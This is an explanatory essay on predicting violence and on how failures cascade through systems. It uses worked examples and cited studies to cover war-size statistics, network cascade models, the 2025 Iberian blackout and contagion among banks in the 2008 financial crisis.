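In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, Bazzi, Blair and colleagues tried to predict local violence a year ahead in Colombia and Indonesia, the two countries with the richest local data. They had two decades of records and hundreds of risk factors for each year. Their machine-learning models reliably identified places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalation. The researchers concluded that even with data this rich, the models fell short of a workable early-warning system.

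New outbreaks are hard to predict partly because they are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 peaceful districts will have an outbreak next year, and that a model catches 8 of them while raising false alarms in 10 per cent of the others. It will flag 107 districts, of which 99 will stay peaceful. Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014), in *Predicting Local Violence*, had this problem in Liberia, where they made forecasts for 242 communities before collecting the data to check them. Their model predicted up to 88 per cent of the violence in 2012, but with so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 per cent. Such forecasts may still be useful for cheap measures, such as a visit by a mediator, but they are a poor basis for sending troops.

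News reports may give some warning of wars between countries. Helbing and colleagues describe a study that searched newspapers for words such as "crisis" and "clash" near the names of 167 countries, week by week from 1902 to 2011. Reports of tension typically became more frequent well before a war began. But tension also rises in many crises that end peacefully.

The VIEWS project, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, up to three years ahead. For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, it asked research teams to forecast a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, because a small risk of a catastrophic war may matter more to a government than the most likely outcome. One simple baseline treated the death tolls of the past 12 months as equally likely to recur.

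Such a baseline is hard to beat on the challenge's main score, which measures the distance between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcome. If a peaceful country has a 5 per cent chance of 20 deaths next month and otherwise none, a baseline that always predicts zero has an average error of 1.00. A forecaster who knows the true risk has an average error of 0.95, only 5 per cent better. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a system can warn of a new war, and evaluators need to score new outbreaks separately.

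Weidmann and Ward's model of the 1992–1995 war in Bosnia falls between these extremes. Its forecasts improved when it included violence in neighbouring areas as well as past violence in the same place. This helps predict where a war will spread, which is easier than predicting when one will start.

### Are wars becoming smaller?

The sizes of wars follow a heavy-tailed distribution, as Richardson noticed. Aaron Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. By his estimate, wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths are only about 3.4 times as common as wars with at least 100,000. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, which makes any trend difficult to detect.

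In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war and other violence have declined over the long run. Clauset found, however, that a process without any trend could have produced the whole record of wars from 1823 to 2003. Of the deadliest quarter of these wars, 19 began between 1823 and 1939 and only five between 1940 and 2003. At the earlier rate, about ten would have begun in the later period. If wars start independently of each other, five or fewer would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But this calculation makes the decline look more certain than it is, because it treats the earlier rate as exactly known and splits the record at a date chosen in hindsight. Clauset estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before anyone could statistically rule out chance.

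Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used similar data but looked for a change in the whole distribution of war sizes, including small wars. They found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars, most likely around 1950. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel (2020) also found a decline after 1950 when they measured deaths as a share of the world's population. These results are compatible with Clauset's, because typical wars may have become less deadly while the record remains too short to show whether the risk of an enormous war has changed.

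## How does one failure become many?

Most blackouts, like most wars, are small, but a few are enormous. The simplest explanation uses a single number, the branching ratio $R$, which is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If $R$ is 0.9, one failure causes 0.9 more on average, those cause 0.81 more, and so on. As long as $R$ is below 1, the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the first failure, is

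$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

A ratio of 0.9 therefore gives an average of 10 failures, and 0.99 gives 100. At exactly 1, the sum grows without limit. Each cascade still ends, but the sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Above 1, a cascade may keep growing until nothing is left to fail.

The table shows how often large cascades occur in a very large system if each failure causes others independently, so that the number it causes follows a Poisson distribution.

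| Branching ratio | Average size | Chance of 100 or more failures | Chance of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | No finite average | 8% | 0.8% |

Ratios of 0.99 and 1 produce almost the same number of moderate cascades, so an operator who has seen only moderate cascades could hardly tell which ratio their system has. Small reductions in the ratio matter most near 1. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98, for example, halves the average cascade size.

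Helbing compares cascades in society to the chain reaction in nuclear fission and asks whether people have built a "global time bomb". A chain reaction grows when each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and a nuclear power station runs steadily because its operators hold this ratio at 1. The comparison explains why a ratio above 1 is dangerous, but it does not show that failures in finance or energy supply spread at such a ratio. To find that out, researchers need to know how one failure causes the next.

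### A threshold for each node

In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts assumed that a node fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed. Suppose this threshold is 18 per cent. A node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A node with six neighbours survives one failure, because one in six is about 17 per cent, but fails after a second.

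Watts called a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to bring it down. A cascade starts among vulnerable nodes and spreads along the links between them. If enough of them fail, better-connected nodes will have several failed neighbours and can fail too, and the cascade can then spread to almost the whole network.

The branching ratio of the early stage follows from the number of links. Let $p_k$ be the share of nodes with $k$ links and $z$ the average number of links. A randomly chosen link leads to a node with $k$ links with probability $kp_k/z$. If that node is vulnerable, it fails and exposes its $k-1$ other neighbours. With a threshold of 18 per cent, only nodes with up to five links are vulnerable, so that

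$$R = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{5} k(k-1)\,p_k.$$

If links join nodes at random, $R$ is 0.5 when nodes have half a link on average, 1.9 when they have three, and 0.3 when they have eight. Large cascades are possible only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range the network is in separate pieces, and above it most nodes have so many working neighbours that one failure makes little difference.

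Watts found that near the upper limit most failures stay small, but a rare one spreads to nearly every node. A long record of small failures is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

Helbing worries about denser networks, but how dangerous they are depends on how failures spread. In Watts's model, a node fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed, and adding links is dangerous only up to a point, after which it protects the network. That protection disappears if a node instead fails after a fixed number of neighbours have failed, as when one infected contact is enough to pass on a disease.

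### When the load moves elsewhere

Failures can also spread because the remaining parts have to do more work. Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled this in *Cascade-Based Attacks on Complex Networks* (2002). In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it. Each node can carry a fixed percentage more than its normal load. When a node fails, traffic moves to the new shortest paths, which can overload other nodes. Those nodes then fail too, and the process repeats.

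On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node shrank the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Removing a random node rarely did much damage.

A smaller example shows how quickly such a cascade can run. Five power lines share a city's demand of 300 megawatts (MW) equally, so each carries 60 MW. Their capacities are 70, 85, 110, 160 and 200 MW, which add up to more than twice the demand. The cascade starts when a tree falls on the strongest line.

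| Lines left | Load on each | Capacity of the weakest | What happens | Cut in demand that would save the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 MW | 70 MW | The weakest fails | 20 MW |
| 3 | 100 MW | 85 MW | The weakest fails | 45 MW |
| 2 | 150 MW | 110 MW | The weakest fails | 80 MW |
| 1 | 300 MW | 160 MW | The last line fails | 140 MW |

If demand had been 280 MW, the four remaining lines would have carried exactly 70 MW each and no more would have failed, but at 281 MW all four would have failed. An operator who disconnects 20 MW of demand right after the first failure keeps the other 280 MW supplied, but the amount that must be disconnected to stop the cascade roughly doubles with each line lost. Banks and suppliers can also pass burdens to each other, though by different rules.

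Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues (2026) write in *Heavy Tails in Dynamic Flow Networks* that structural failures "spread locally", as in wildfires, whereas the next part to overload may be far from the last one.

### When the money for repairs runs out

In the models so far, nobody repairs anything during the cascade. Helbing's *Nature* article includes a simulation in which repair competes with the spread of damage. It has 2,500 nodes on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Most nodes have four neighbours, and a few also have a link to a distant node, like an air route in an epidemic. In each time step:

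- A healthy node fails by itself with probability 0.001, and each failed neighbour can make it fail with probability 0.08.
- A failed node recovers with probability 0.4, provided the shared budget can pay 80 units for the repair.
- Each healthy node adds 1 unit to the budget.

While there is money, a failed node recovers after 2.5 steps on average. In that time it can cause at most about $4 \times 0.08 \times 2.5 = 0.8$ further failures, so cascades tend to die out. A fifth link raises that maximum to about 1.

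The budget starts to shrink once about 76 nodes, or 3 per cent, have failed at the same time, because repairing 40 per cent of them in one step costs about 2,430 units, slightly more than the remaining nodes earn. Suppose the savings run out when 500 nodes have failed. The 2,000 healthy nodes can then pay for only 25 repairs per step instead of 200. Failed nodes wait about 20 steps for repair, so they have eight times as long to spread the damage, and every further failure reduces the income again. This is why damage explodes in the simulation, and why Helbing wants people to stop cascades at the very beginning.

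The simulation shows that a branching ratio can rise during a cascade. How much it would rise in reality depends on the cost of repairs, and Helbing's figure of 80 does not come from any real system. Most damaged systems can get help from outside. After the 2025 blackout, for example, Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France and Morocco. A failure that affected every country at once would be closer to the simulation.

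### Electricity does not take the shortest path

Power grids are a good test for these models because engineers know the physical laws and keep detailed records. In Motter and Lai's model, traffic follows the shortest path, but electricity spreads over every available route, with more flowing where there is less opposition. If two lines connect a power station to a city and one has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the other, 90 MW will divide into 60 and 30. A shortest-path model sends all 90 MW along one line, so if that line can carry at most 80 MW, the model wrongly predicts an overload.

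Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, examined how power networks respond to random failures and deliberate attacks. They measured the damage using two measures based only on the map of connections (the typical length of the shortest paths and the loss of connectivity) and the size of the blackout in a model of cascading power failures. They concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability by the map alone can be misleading.

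Network theorists often treat a system as working if most of it remains connected. In *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) describe this as a minimum requirement. They report that researchers disagree on how small the largest connected part must become before the system counts as broken. Published thresholds range from 1 to 80 per cent of the original size. Staying connected is also not enough, since an electricity grid can lose power even when all its lines remain in place.

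Later models calculate the flows. A common simplification, linear power flow, treats the power on a line as

$$F = \frac{\theta_1 - \theta_2}{X},$$

where $X$ is the line's reactance and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the phase angles at its ends, which measure how far the alternating voltage at one end runs ahead of the other. When a line fails, the computer solves these equations again for the whole grid and looks for overloads. Yang Yang, Takashi Nishikawa and Adilson Motter (2017) studied cascades in the North American grid under many different conditions. Only a small but central part of it was vulnerable, and large cascades were much more likely to start near that part.

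Engineers still use this approach. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Joule* that simulated billions of possible triggers in Europe's grid. In the simulations, as wind and solar power replaced coal and gas, long-distance lines carried more power, and blackouts became more likely and larger. Spending an extra €1.1 to 2.5 billion a year on the grid, about 2 per cent of the system's present cost, could reduce that risk. But Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, points out that linear power flow cannot represent unstable voltages, which were the problem in Spain in 2025, because it assumes every voltage stays at its normal level.

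### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, about 55 million people lost power, almost all in Spain and Portugal (Bialek, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2026). An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years, and the first on the continental grid in which generators disconnected one after another while the voltage rose.

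In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth 100 times a second without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one can produce it. Reactive power does not travel far, so operators have to control voltage locally.

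At noon, wind and solar plants were generating about 70 per cent of Spain's electricity, much of it in the south-west. Most of them absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. This made possible a vicious circle:

1. The voltage at a plant passes the level at which its protection disconnects it.
2. The grid loses the plant's output and also the reactive power it was absorbing.
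3. Nearby lines carry less power, so they absorb less reactive power too.
4. The voltage rises at other plants, and some of them disconnect.

The trouble began with oscillations in Iberia's power and voltage, which rose and fell about once every 1.6 seconds from 12:03 to 12:08. Bialek reports that investigators traced them to the controls of one renewable plant. A slower oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe followed from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators calmed both by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors (coils that absorb reactive power). These steps all raised the voltage, though it stayed within its limits.

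The times and quantities below come from the panel's two reports, as given in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Modern Power Systems, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid is below 420 kV, with no notable oscillations | None |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect, and demand on local grids rises | About 525 MW, including the extra demand |
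| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants, with 417.9 kV on the main grid | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a reading of 435.4 kV | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:20–12:33:22 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France open | Cascade continues |
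| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses | All |

The disconnection may partly explain the high reading at Badajoz, because the instruments average over a short period. During the same minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this reduction alone cut the absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars.

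As the frequency fell, automatic systems disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. This is the right response to an overload cascade, but here it made the voltage problem worse, because the customers had been absorbing reactive power and disconnecting them left the lines even more lightly loaded. Investigators found that the blackout would have happened even without these disconnections.

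### Why could nobody stop it?

Operators in Spain switched reactors by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The final report found that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only ten conventional power stations were providing automatic voltage control, and several fell short of the reactive power expected of them.

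The safety margin was also small. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400-kV grid, and plants could disconnect above that same level. Some Spanish plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Portugal's limit was 420 kV, and all but its smallest wind and solar plants help control the voltage. No generator there disconnected until the Spanish system was already collapsing.

The usual safety checks gave little warning. Digital Substation reports that the grid had been "N-1 secure" that morning, meaning it should have survived the loss of any single component. The voltage had fluctuated since 10:30, but within the normal range. Even the final surge did not count as a voltage violation under the official classification, which requires more than 30 seconds above 1.1 times the normal level. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), a blog post that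 reproduces part of the final report, gives the time in Spain as 16 seconds.

This supports Helbing's view that people should examine interactions as well as components. The operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations, which moved the grid closer to a different instability. But this was not a case of a system failing although every part did its job. Some protection settings broke the rules, and Spain's competition authority opened investigations into the grid operator and large power companies in April 2026. Bialek mainly blames Spain for adding renewable plants faster than it adapted the grid's controls. Acosta (2026) reported in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that, by late October 2026, the operator had enabled voltage control on 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity capable of it.

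The mechanism may also occur outside Spain. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E investigation had identified overvoltage as the cause of a blackout in North Macedonia.

### Which models could have produced this cascade?

| Model | What a failure passes on | Could it produce the Iberian cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| Watts's thresholds | A failed neighbour | Only if modellers redefine neighbours and thresholds in terms of voltage |
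| Motter and Lai's overloads | Extra load | No, because disconnections in Spain reduced the load on lines |
| Linear power flow | Power on other lines | No, because all voltages are fixed |
| Albustami and Taha's voltage model | A rise in voltage | Yes, in simulation |

The overload models get the effect of lower demand backwards for this event. In the example with five lines, lower demand always made the city safer, but in Spain lighter loads pushed the voltage up. Adding more detail about line capacities would not correct this. Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez (2026), in *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025*, note that even specialists had written mostly about voltage collapse rather than voltage rise.

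Albustami and Taha keep the idea of a threshold but measure it where a plant's protective relay measures it. In the simplest case, the disconnection of plant $j$ makes plant $i$ disconnect if

$$\frac{S_{ij}\,Q_j}{n_i\,h_i} \ge 1.$$

Here $Q_j$ is the reactive power that plant $j$ was absorbing, $S_{ij}$ is the voltage rise at $i$'s connection to the grid for each megavar lost at $j$, $n_i$ is the ratio of $i$'s transformer, and $h_i$ is the remaining margin before $i$'s relay acts. Suppose $Q_j$ is 165 megavars, as at Granada, $S_{ij}$ is 0.02 kV per megavar, and $n_i$ is 1. The voltage at $i$ then rises by 3.3 kV. A plant with a margin of 5 kV stays connected, but a second loss of the same size disconnects it.

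Their full method also includes relay delays and automatic controls. They tested it on four standard grids and on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. The method identified every event that caused a further disconnection within the period they examined. These tests used simulations, and the researchers already knew how the blackout had happened. A real operator would also need to know the voltage at each relay, which control rooms often do not measure.

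### Can a system drift towards the tipping point by itself?

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described how a system could reach a branching ratio of exactly 1 without anyone adjusting it. They called this self-organised criticality. In their sandpile model, a computer drops grains on random squares of a grid. A square that holds four grains topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile.

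When the pile has little sand, most avalanches stop at once and sand builds up. When it has a lot, large avalanches carry sand over the edge. The pile therefore settles in between, where the branching ratio is close to 1 and avalanches of every size occur. A large avalanche starts with a single ordinary grain, just as a small one does.

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues proposed that power grids behave in the same way. Growing demand uses up spare capacity until blackouts become frequent. Engineers then strengthen the grid, and demand grows again. If so, an upgrade makes the grid safer only for a while. This explanation is plausible for blackouts caused by overloads, but it does not describe the 2025 blackout in Spain, where lines were lightly loaded and the mix of generators had changed.

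Some systems that resemble a sandpile are not critical. Vidar Frette and colleagues (1996) found the expected pattern of avalanches in piles of long-grained rice but not in piles of rounder grains. Janicka and colleagues argue that the sandpile model cannot represent overloads, because its grains move only to neighbouring squares.

### What heavy tails mean for insurers

For a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, called a power law or Pareto distribution, the probability of a loss greater than $x$ is roughly

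$$P(X > x) \approx K x^{-\alpha}$$

when $x$ is large. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means that extreme losses are more common. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance, which measures how widely losses are spread, is infinite. If it is 1 or less, even the mean is infinite.

Insurance works because the average of many independent claims is more predictable than a single claim. If the variance is finite, insuring 100 times as many customers makes the average claim ten times steadier. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it becomes only about 4.6 times steadier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the exponent for a cascade with $R = 1$, pooling does not help, because the largest claim dominates the total and the average claim tends to grow as the insurer takes on more customers.

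Real losses have an upper limit, since a blackout cannot affect more people than a country has. The mean is then finite but depends heavily on the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a smallest possible loss of €1 million, an insurer that pays at most €100 million per claim has an expected payment of €19 million. Raising the limit to €10 billion raises the expected payment to €199 million. An insurer can therefore offer cover with a limit, but someone else has to bear the losses above it.

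Helbing thinks some systems would stay unpredictable even with complete data, because their means and variances are infinite. If the output of one such system feeds into another, he argues, nobody can predict or control the damage in the second. This goes too far, because an infinite mean makes it hard to forecast an average from past losses but does not stop anyone from measuring an input when it arrives. For example, city populations vary enormously, but a grid operator still knows how many people live in Madrid.

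### Are the tails really that heavy?

Researchers often plotted event sizes on logarithmic scales and took a straight line as evidence of a power law. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman showed why this is not enough in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009). Other distributions also look straight over a limited range. They proposed three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent, and the size above which the power law begins, with methods that do not rely on fitting a line by eye or by least squares.
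2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law. If 10 per cent of them or fewer fit as badly as the real data, reject it.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives, such as the log-normal distribution, whose variance is finite.

Of 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, 17 passed the second step. When the researchers also considered the alternatives, only the frequencies of words in a text gave truly convincing support for a power law.

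One data set lists how many customers lost power in each of 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. A power law with $\alpha$ of about 1.3 ± 0.3 fitted the largest blackouts, which would imply a finite mean and an infinite variance. But only about 59 blackouts were large enough to include in the fit, and a log-normal distribution fitted about equally well. Large blackouts are clearly far more common than a bell curve implies, but these data are not enough to establish that the variance is infinite.

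The estimate is also far from the 0.5 that a simple branching process predicts at its tipping point, $R = 1$. The comparison is not exact, because the model counts failed components rather than customers, but it does not support the idea that grids sit at that tipping point.

### Do large events come from inside the system?

Helbing argues that extreme events can result from a system's own dynamics instead of a large outside shock. Janicka and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which a network's heavy tails come from the demand on it. Cities vary greatly in size, so they need very different amounts of power. In the model, planners set each line's capacity according to expected demand. A random failure then shifts the flows, and overloaded lines may fail until the cascade stops.

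The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, if city sizes have exponent $\alpha$, the cost of cascades has exponent $\alpha/\delta$, where $\delta$ describes how cost grows with scale. If doubling every city doubles the cost, $\delta$ is 1 and the exponent stays the same. If it quadruples the cost, $\delta$ is 2 and the exponent halves, which makes the tail much heavier. The largest cascades typically happen because one city is much bigger than the others. Extra capacity lowers $K$, which makes all large failures rarer but generally doesn't change the exponent.

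Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's data fit this account fairly well. Their estimated exponent for the populations of American cities is about 1.4, close to the 1.3 for blackouts. But two similar exponents are weak evidence, especially when one of them is so uncertain. A stronger test would compare countries whose city sizes follow different distributions. The theory also covers only overloads, so it does not apply to a cascade like Spain's.

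The Iberian blackout is a clear case of a large blackout that arose within the grid itself. No storm or attack preceded it. Europe's grid keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, and Spain had lost only about 2,500 MW when the voltage surged out of control. In 2017, by contrast, Hurricane Maria cut off power to almost all of Puerto Rico by destroying lines across the island. Blackout statistics combine both kinds of event, so the shape of the tail of the size distribution cannot be used to work out how much of the damage came from failures spreading through the networks. Investigators have to compare each blackout with the disturbance that started it.

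## How do shocks spread through banks and supply chains?

When a bank fails, its lenders bear the loss. They can absorb a larger loss if more of them share it, but if the loss is too large for all of them together, sharing it makes them all fail.

Suppose a bank fails, which may affect four other banks, each with capital of 4. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and a bank fails when losses use up its capital. The table compares three ways the banks could be linked.

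| Loss | Four creditors share it evenly | One creditor bears it, and owes money to the next bank in a chain | One isolated creditor bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Each loses 3, none fails | Three fail | One fails |
| 20 | Each loses 5, all four fail | All four fail | One fails |

In the chain, a loss of 12 uses up the first bank's capital of 4, so it leaves 8 unpaid to the second bank, which in turn leaves 4 unpaid to the third. Sharing protects the banks up to a loss of 16, their combined capital. When the isolated creditor loses 20, its depositors and other outside lenders bear the 16 it cannot absorb, compared with only 4 if all four banks share the loss. Isolation therefore protects other banks but leaves larger losses for depositors or whoever insures them.

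Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013; final version 2015) prove a general version of this result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. In their model, the banks' debts to each other are equal and large. If a shock to one bank is smaller than all the banks' combined spare cash, the safest network is one in which every bank lends equally to every other, and the most fragile is a ring. If the shock is larger, the fully linked network becomes as fragile as the ring, and a network of separate groups with few loans between them is safer.

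They also show that a large shock causes all banks within a certain distance of its source to fail. This distance is the average number of steps in a random walk that starts at a bank and moves from lender to borrower, with a probability proportional to the size of the loan, until it reaches the bank that suffered the shock. In a fully linked network of five banks, every other bank is four steps from the source on average. In a ring of five, the furthest bank is also four steps away, which is why the two networks are equally fragile. Most common measures of a bank's importance use other distances and may pick out the wrong banks.

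### Rare failures that take everyone down

*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008), a draft from six months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, applies the threshold model of cascades to the balance sheets of 1,000 simulated banks. Each bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, split evenly among its borrowers. A bank that has lent to four others loses 5 if one of them fails and repays nothing, so it fails too. A bank that has lent to eight loses only 2.5 and survives until a second borrower fails.

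When banks had three or four borrowers on average, a single random failure brought down more than 5 per cent of the system in about 80 per cent of simulation runs. When they had more than eight, this happened at most five times in 1,000 runs, but each time every bank failed. The later version of *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) concludes that nobody should have taken the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 as a reliable guide to its future resilience.

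Simulations based on actual or estimated loans between real banks are less alarming. Gai and Kapadia cite studies that found little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. Banking crises would probably be rarer if trouble spread only through direct losses on loans.

### What does DebtRank measure?

In the models above, a bank harms its lenders only when it fails. But a loan to a weakened bank is already worth less, because the bank is less likely to repay it. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) proposed an index that includes this effect. A bank's DebtRank is the share of the network's total economic value that its distress or failure would affect, not counting the initial damage to the bank.

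Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived a similar rule from banks' accounts. When a borrower loses some share of its capital, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same share. If $h_i$ is the share of its original capital that bank $i$ has lost, the further loss in each round is

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{E_i}\,\Delta h_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the amount that bank $i$ has lent to bank $j$, $E_i$ is the original capital of bank $i$, and $\Delta h_j$ is the loss of bank $j$ in the round before. Suppose a bank with capital of 4 has lent 2 to another. If the borrower loses half its capital, the lender writes off 1, a quarter of its own capital. Its own lenders then write down their loans by a quarter.

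Losses can also return to the bank where they started. If two banks with capital of 4 have each lent 2 to the other, each round of losses is half the size of the one before. If one bank initially loses 10 per cent of its capital, its total loss is 13.3 per cent and the other bank's is 6.7 per cent. If each has lent 6, every round is 1.5 times the size of the last, and the losses grow until a bank fails. In a larger network, this multiplier is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios $A_{ij}/E_i$, which plays the same role as the branching ratio. If every bank lends the same multiple of its capital to other banks, the eigenvalue equals that multiple.

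The original DebtRank let each bank pass on losses only once, to avoid counting the same damage more than once. Bardoscia and colleagues dropped this restriction and found that total losses for European banks were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large.

The results depend heavily on the rule for writing down loans. Each of Gai and Kapadia's simulated banks lends five times its capital to other banks, so under Bardoscia and colleagues' rule even a small loss would grow until a bank failed. In Gai and Kapadia's own model, the same loss would have no further effect. Bardoscia and colleagues' rule is probably too harsh for small losses, since a bank that has lost a tenth of its capital will usually still repay in full. *Entangling credit and funding shocks in interbank markets* (2016) also notes that most loans between banks last only overnight. A worried lender can refuse to renew the loan, which harms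 the borrower instead of the lender.

Missing data also limit applications of the index. Bardoscia and colleagues studied 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013 and assumed that all their assets outside the interbank market lost 0.5 per cent of their value. Contagion multiplied the direct losses by about six during the crisis and by about three in normal periods. But they knew only how much each bank had lent and borrowed in total, so they generated 100 plausible networks that matched these totals.

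Battiston and colleagues studied the 22 institutions that received the most emergency credit from the US Federal Reserve between 2008 and 2010. The institutions' average DebtRank rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak, when many of them could each have affected more than 70 per cent of the value in the network. They proposed DebtRank as a possible early warning. But the loans between the institutions were secret, so the team instead used their shareholdings in each other at the end of 2007, and scaled up the links as the institutions' market values fell. The rise in DebtRank therefore came from falling share prices, which were already public, and not from any observed change in the network.

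### Selling the same assets

Banks can harm each other without lending to each other if they own the same kinds of assets. A bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 has capital of 5, so its assets are 20 times its capital. If asset prices fall by 1 per cent, its capital drops to 4. To get back to a ratio of 20, it must reduce its assets from 99 to 80 by selling 19 and repaying debt. If many banks do this together, prices fall further and they all have to sell more.

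Gai and Kapadia added a simple version of this to their simulation. Failed banks sell all their outside assets, and the price falls to

$$q = e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $x$ is the share of the system's assets sold and $\alpha$ is about 1.05, so that selling a tenth of all assets lowers the price by 10 per cent. Each simulated bank holds 80 in such assets against capital of 4, so a fall of 5 per cent ruins it. By this formula, sales of about 5 per cent of the system's assets are enough to ruin every remaining bank, whoever has lent to whom. In reality banks start selling before any of them fails, which Gai and Kapadia say makes their estimate of this effect too low.

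*Default Cascades in Complex Networks* (Roukny, Bersini and colleagues, 2013) compared several patterns of loans between banks and found that the pattern substantially affects the spread of defaults, but generally only when the market is illiquid, meaning that sellers can find buyers only at much lower prices.

### Did dense networks cause the 2008 crisis?

In his *Nature* article, Helbing uses the financial crisis as one of his main examples of systemic instability. He argues that banks that diversify to reduce their own risks can create systemic risk if the network becomes too dense. He also points to the growth of derivatives, such as credit default swaps (which pay out if a borrower defaults), to a total volume several times the world's annual output.

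*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (2016) shows theoretically that market integration and diversification can make a banking system unstable by creating loops of loans around which losses can travel. Financial links proved dangerous in practice at the insurer AIG, which had sold so many credit default swaps that the US government lent it $85 billion in September 2008, partly to protect the banks on the other side of those contracts.

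Other accounts emphasise leverage (how much firms borrow relative to their capital) and short-term funding. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the investment bank Bear Stearns had ended 2007 with $11.8 billion in capital and $383.6 billion in debts, and was borrowing up to $70 billion overnight. A fall of about 3 per cent in its assets' value would have wiped out its capital, and lenders could withdraw much of its funding the next morning.

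Gary Gorton and Andrew Metrick described the crisis as a run on repo, a market in which banks borrow for short periods against securities. Early in 2007, a bank could borrow almost the full value of many securities. By late 2008, lenders in their sample demanded an average discount of nearly 50 per cent, so a bank that had borrowed $100 against a security had to find about $50 elsewhere or sell the security. Arvind Krishnamurthy, Stefan Nagel and Dmitry Orlov (2014) found that this run was smaller than the collapse of the market for asset-backed commercial paper, another form of short-term borrowing. The two accounts differ on which market mattered more, but both describe short-term lenders withdrawing funding.

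The aftermath of Lehman Brothers' failure supports the funding account. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, just over 1 per cent of its assets. The loss pushed the value of its shares below the $1 that investors expected. This set off a run in which investors withdrew about $310 billion from similar funds within a week, though most of those funds had lost little or nothing on Lehman.

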